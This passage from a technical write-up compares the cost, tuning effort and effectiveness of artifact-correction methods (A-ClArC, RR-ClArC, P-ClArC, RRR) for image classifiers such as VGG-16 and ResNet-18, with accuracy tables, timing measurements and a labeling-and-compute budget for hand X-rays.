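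Follicles has more counterexamples, but choosing a model by validation score was unreliable there even with correct labels. Some of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores did worse on the test set than the uncorrected network, though the top-scoring model also did best on the test set. With SpRAy's labels, the validation scores no longer had any clear relation to the test results. More than a third of the images SpRAy identified as small growing follicles, one of the two rare groups, were mislabeled. A hospital would gain more from having an expert check the labels of the few dozen validation images in the rare groups than from extending the search.

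### A-ClArC with twenty cleaned images

Another group tested A-ClArC with only 20 cleaned training images, from which they had removed the artifact (*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, 2026). The artifact was an added pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on the ISIC skin photographs it was the colored patches that appear naturally beside some benign lesions. The table gives accuracy in percent within the biased class, first on clean images and then on images with the artifact.

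| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4 / 100.0 | 16.9 / 17.1 | 76.8 / 79.3 |
| ImageNet | 81.3 / 91.7 | 8.3 / 10.9 | 75.7 / 82.3 |
| ISIC | 61.5 / 87.5 | – | 54.5 / 59.5 |

A network that ignores the artifact would have the same accuracy on both kinds of image. A-ClArC reduces the difference in accuracy on all three datasets. The reduction is largest on ISIC, from 26 points to 5, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images leaves a difference of 11.5 points.

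However, a small difference can also mean that the network rarely predicts the class, as with P-ClArC. A-ClArC seems to have a milder form of this problem. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy in the biased class fell by 17.7 points, which would lower overall accuracy by about 1.8 points, since the class is one of ten. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so nearly all the loss was probably in the biased class. This would happen if the head compensated for the added artifact by subtracting a constant from that class's score. Testing images of other classes with the artifact would show whether the head had also stopped responding to it, but the spurious-correlation test included only the biased class.

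## What each method costs to run and tune

A-ClArC and RR-ClArC both fine-tune only the head, so a single run of either usually takes little longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Labeling the images and trying out settings take more work.

### Where the computation goes

An ordinary fine-tuning step runs a batch of images forward through the whole network, then backward through only the head, because the feature extractor is frozen. The backward pass through the head takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass through it, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights.

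In this step, A-ClArC also takes the dot product of the activations and the CAV, then adds a multiple of the CAV to the activations. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, an image has $512 \cdot 14 \cdot 14 = 100{,}352$ activations, so this takes about 200,000 multiplications, compared with about 124 million for a forward pass through the head.

RR-ClArC first needs the slope $s$ along the CAV, which takes an extra backward pass from the class scores to layer $l$. To reduce the penalty $s^2$, it must then work out how each weight $w$ affects the slope:

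$$\frac{\partial s^2}{\partial w} = 2s\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial w}.$$

The slope is itself the result of a backward pass, so the software has to record that pass and differentiate through it. A head with one hidden layer shows what this involves. If its score is $\sum_j c_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot a)$, the slope is

$$s = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} c_j\,(w_j \cdot h),$$

where a neuron is active if its ReLU has a positive input. The derivative of $s$ with respect to $c_j$ is $w_j \cdot h$, and the derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $c_j h$. Each layer's update depends on the weights of the other layer, so the calculation has to go through the whole head again. It never needs the full matrix of second derivatives, which would be impossibly large for the roughly 120 million weights in VGG-16's head.

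With ReLU neurons, the first backward pass takes about one unit of computation and the differentiation about two, so training the head takes about six units instead of three. How much this adds to the total depends on where the network is cut. VGG-16's convolutional layers do more than 99% of the arithmetic in a forward pass, so RR-ClArC should add only 2 or 3% to the total if the cut comes after the last of them. If the cut is near the input, the head is almost the whole network and the total roughly doubles. Delzer and Bender searched over the layers of a ResNet-18 and found that RR-ClArC lengthened an epoch by about 10% to 100%, depending on the layer.

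RRR penalizes gradients at the pixels, so it has to do the same double differentiation through the entire network.

Forward-mode differentiation may compute RR-ClArC's penalty with less computation than the backward passes used in the published experiments. In the small example, this means finding the slope by sending $h$ forward through the head while keeping the same neurons active. One pass gives the slopes of all class scores, so random signs would be unnecessary even with 1,000 classes.

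### Measured times

Dreyer and colleagues timed the methods on one NVIDIA V100 graphics card, with 10 runs for each combination of method, network and dataset. The figures below are changes in time per epoch relative to ordinary fine-tuning. They are averages over the four datasets, except in the two columns that split up RR-ClArC's results.

| Network | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC | RR-ClArC on CelebA | RR-ClArC on the other three | RRR |
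|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | +2.3% | +20.5% | +66.7% | +2.4% to +9.8% | +73.3% |
| ResNet-18 | −0.3% | +8.1% | +29.2% | +0.2% to +2.2% | +23.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | +0.6% | +15.4% | +53.8% | +1.2% to +4.3% | +755.9% |

A-ClArC's differences are mostly noise. Its largest increase, 6.7% for VGG-16 on ImageNet, has an error of 4.3 points.

RR-ClArC's averages depend heavily on CelebA. Without that dataset, they fall to 5.1%, 1.1% and 2.7%. The extra arithmetic can't explain CelebA's figures, because ResNet-18's head is only a pooling step and one linear layer, and another pass through it should take almost no time. More likely, each batch adds a fixed software overhead, which slow image loading hides on the other datasets. An ordinary epoch on the hand X-rays took 91 seconds with VGG-16 and 88 with each of the other two networks, even though VGG-16 needs about 40 times as much arithmetic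 per image as EfficientNet-B0. The graphics card was therefore probably idle much of the time while images loaded. CelebA's portraits are small files that load quickly, so any extra work makes the epoch longer.

RRR was slowest with EfficientNet-B0 on the skin photographs, where an epoch took 1,383 seconds instead of 105, about 13 times as long. Dreyer and colleagues trace the delay to the weight update, where the computation graph seems to grow very large. EfficientNet's smooth activation function may contribute because, unlike ReLU's, its second derivative isn't zero almost everywhere. But the same network needed only 127 seconds per epoch on CelebA, which has more training images, so something else must have differed between the two datasets.

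### How many runs it takes

Total training time depends far more on the number of runs than on the time per epoch. Dreyer and colleagues tested 22 values of $\lambda$, from 50 to $10^{12}$, training for 10 epochs with each. This takes 220 epochs for every network and dataset, compared with 10 for a single A-ClArC run.

A search this wide is hard to avoid for a new network, since the best $\lambda$ varies so much between networks. The range may be narrower for a network that someone has already corrected on another dataset. For VGG-16, the best values on the X-rays, skin photographs and portraits were all between $10^8$ and $5 \cdot 10^8$. The best values for ResNet-18 varied more, with $5 \cdot 10^8$ on the portraits and $10^{11}$ on the skin photographs.

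One could also drop poor candidates early. Running all 22 values for one epoch, the best six for three more epochs, and the best two for the remaining six epochs would take $22 + 18 + 12 = 52$ epochs. However, weak penalties may take longer to have their full effect, in which case this procedure would favor strong ones.

A-ClArC also requires the user to choose a layer, the probability of adding the artifact, and how strongly to mix it into the activations, though experimenters have hardly tuned these settings. Anders and colleagues set both the probability and the mixing ratio to 50% in their feature-space experiments on ImageNet, and tried three positions in VGG-16 (the input, layer 4 and layer 10). They called the fine-tuning "tedious and time-consuming", even though they used only 100 of the 1,000 classes and 10 epochs per run.

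The best position depended on the artifact. A pattern of puzzle pieces printed over "jigsaw puzzle" images was easiest to unlearn at the input, while layer 10 worked best for the mannequin heads often seen in images of the class "stole" (a kind of shawl). A search over three layers, three probabilities and two mixing ratios would take 18 runs, almost as many as the search over $\lambda$, so the 22-to-1 difference in the 2024 experiments partly reflects how little A-ClArC was tuned. $\lambda$ is still harder to guess, because it can be wrong by a factor of a billion, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

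The search grows quickly when the layer and the CAV are open as well. Delzer and Bender varied the following settings:

- the layer, with 13 positions for P-ClArC
- the class from which they computed the CAV (two options)
- the type of CAV, either an SVM-CAV or a pattern-CAV
- the summary of each filter's grid: its maximum, its average or all of its values
- for RR-ClArC only, $\lambda$ from 0.1 to $10^7$, the class weights $m$, and either the squared slope or the cosine as the penalty

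The first four settings allow up to $13 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 156$ combinations. RR-ClArC also has nine powers of ten for $\lambda$, two choices of $m$ and two forms of penalty, which would bring its total to 5,616. The study doesn't report the number of runs. If each run took five minutes, the full grid would take almost 20 days on one machine, even though most of the training sets contain only 800 images.

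RR-ClArC also needed more epochs in this study. P-ClArC never took more than 25, and a run usually finished within two minutes. According to the results section, RR-ClArC sometimes took over 200 before validation accuracy settled, although the set-up description gives a limit of 100. Good settings did not carry over from one dataset to another, or even between the symmetric and asymmetric versions of the same dataset.

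The CAV itself costs almost nothing. Delzer and Bender computed pattern-CAVs in seconds on an ordinary processor, and SVM-CAVs usually took only slightly longer.

### The shared cost of labels

Both methods need artifact labels for a representative set of images from the biased class. Choosing settings well requires more labels, or validation images with an inserted artifact. RRR also needs a mask for each image.

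Labeling by eye is quick for a watermark but impossible for the hidden messages in the skin photographs. SpRAy can reduce the work, but Delzer and Bender still had to draw the groups by hand and choose the layer for the heatmaps by trial and error. An intermediate layer worked best for the simple squares, while one of the last layers worked best for most of the other datasets. They also found it best to compare several plots, made with different methods and settings, before deciding on the groups.

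If nobody knows which class has an artifact, finding it takes additional work. Anders and colleagues ranked all 1,000 ImageNet classes by a separability score, which measures how clearly a class's heatmaps fall into groups, and then checked 103 classes by eye. Among the 20 top-ranked classes, the score was a good guide to which ones had an artifact, but a low score did not rule one out.

The most distinct group within a class did not always reveal an artifact. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained good examples of the class, and the third had pictures of men's bare upper bodies, so someone still has to look at the groups and decide which features are irrelevant.

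### Storing the activations

Both methods should be able to avoid most of the repeated computation because the feature extractor is frozen. An unchanged input image produces the same activations in every epoch, as long as the frozen layers also keep their normalization statistics fixed. One could compute the activations once, save them and train every candidate head on the saved copies. RRR can't use this shortcut because it needs gradients with respect to the input pixels.

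The activations at VGG-16's last convolutional layer take about 0.4 megabytes per image at standard precision, or 4 gigabytes for the 10,089 hand X-rays in the training set and about 460 gigabytes for ImageNet. Activations from earlier layers take much more space. Those from the first convolutional layer would take 130 gigabytes for the X-rays alone.

The shortcut doesn't work directly if training uses random crops, flips or other changes to the images, because each altered version has its own activations. One could save several versions of each image, but this takes more storage and provides less variety than fresh random changes would.

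Using saved activations would increase RR-ClArC's overhead relative to A-ClArC, because only the head would still have to run, and RR-ClArC needs about twice as much computation there. Both methods would be so fast, however, that the difference would rarely matter.

### A budget for the hand X-rays

The measured times give a rough estimate of how long it takes to correct VGG-16 on the hand X-rays, assuming that about 4,000 training images belong to the biased age group and that a person needs three seconds to label each one.

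| Task | Epochs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling 4,000 X-rays | – | 3.3 hours of a person's time |
| Computing a pattern-CAV | less than 1 | about 1 minute |
| A-ClArC, one run | 10 | 15 minutes |
| A-ClArC, 18 combinations of settings | 180 | 4.6 hours |
| RR-ClArC, one run | 10 | 16 minutes |
| RR-ClArC, 22 values of $\lambda$ | 220 | 5.7 hours |
| RRR, 22 values of its penalty strength | 220 | 9.0 hours |

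The 18 combinations include three layers, and the budget uses the same running time for each. Earlier layers would take longer because the backward pass would cover more of the network. With EfficientNet-B0, the search over $\lambda$ would take 5.4 hours for RR-ClArC and 61 hours for RRR.

A full search over $\lambda$ makes more than twice as many passes through the data as the original 100 epochs of training. But each epoch of full training needs up to three times as much arithmetic as a search epoch, because the backward pass covers every layer, so the two may take about the same amount of computation. A single correction run takes much less computation than retraining, but a complete search may not.

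Saving the activations would shorten training. Computing them takes about a minute and a half, and training VGG-16's head on them might take three seconds per epoch, a guess based on the amount of arithmetic. All 220 epochs would then take about 11 minutes, far less than the 3.3 hours of labeling.
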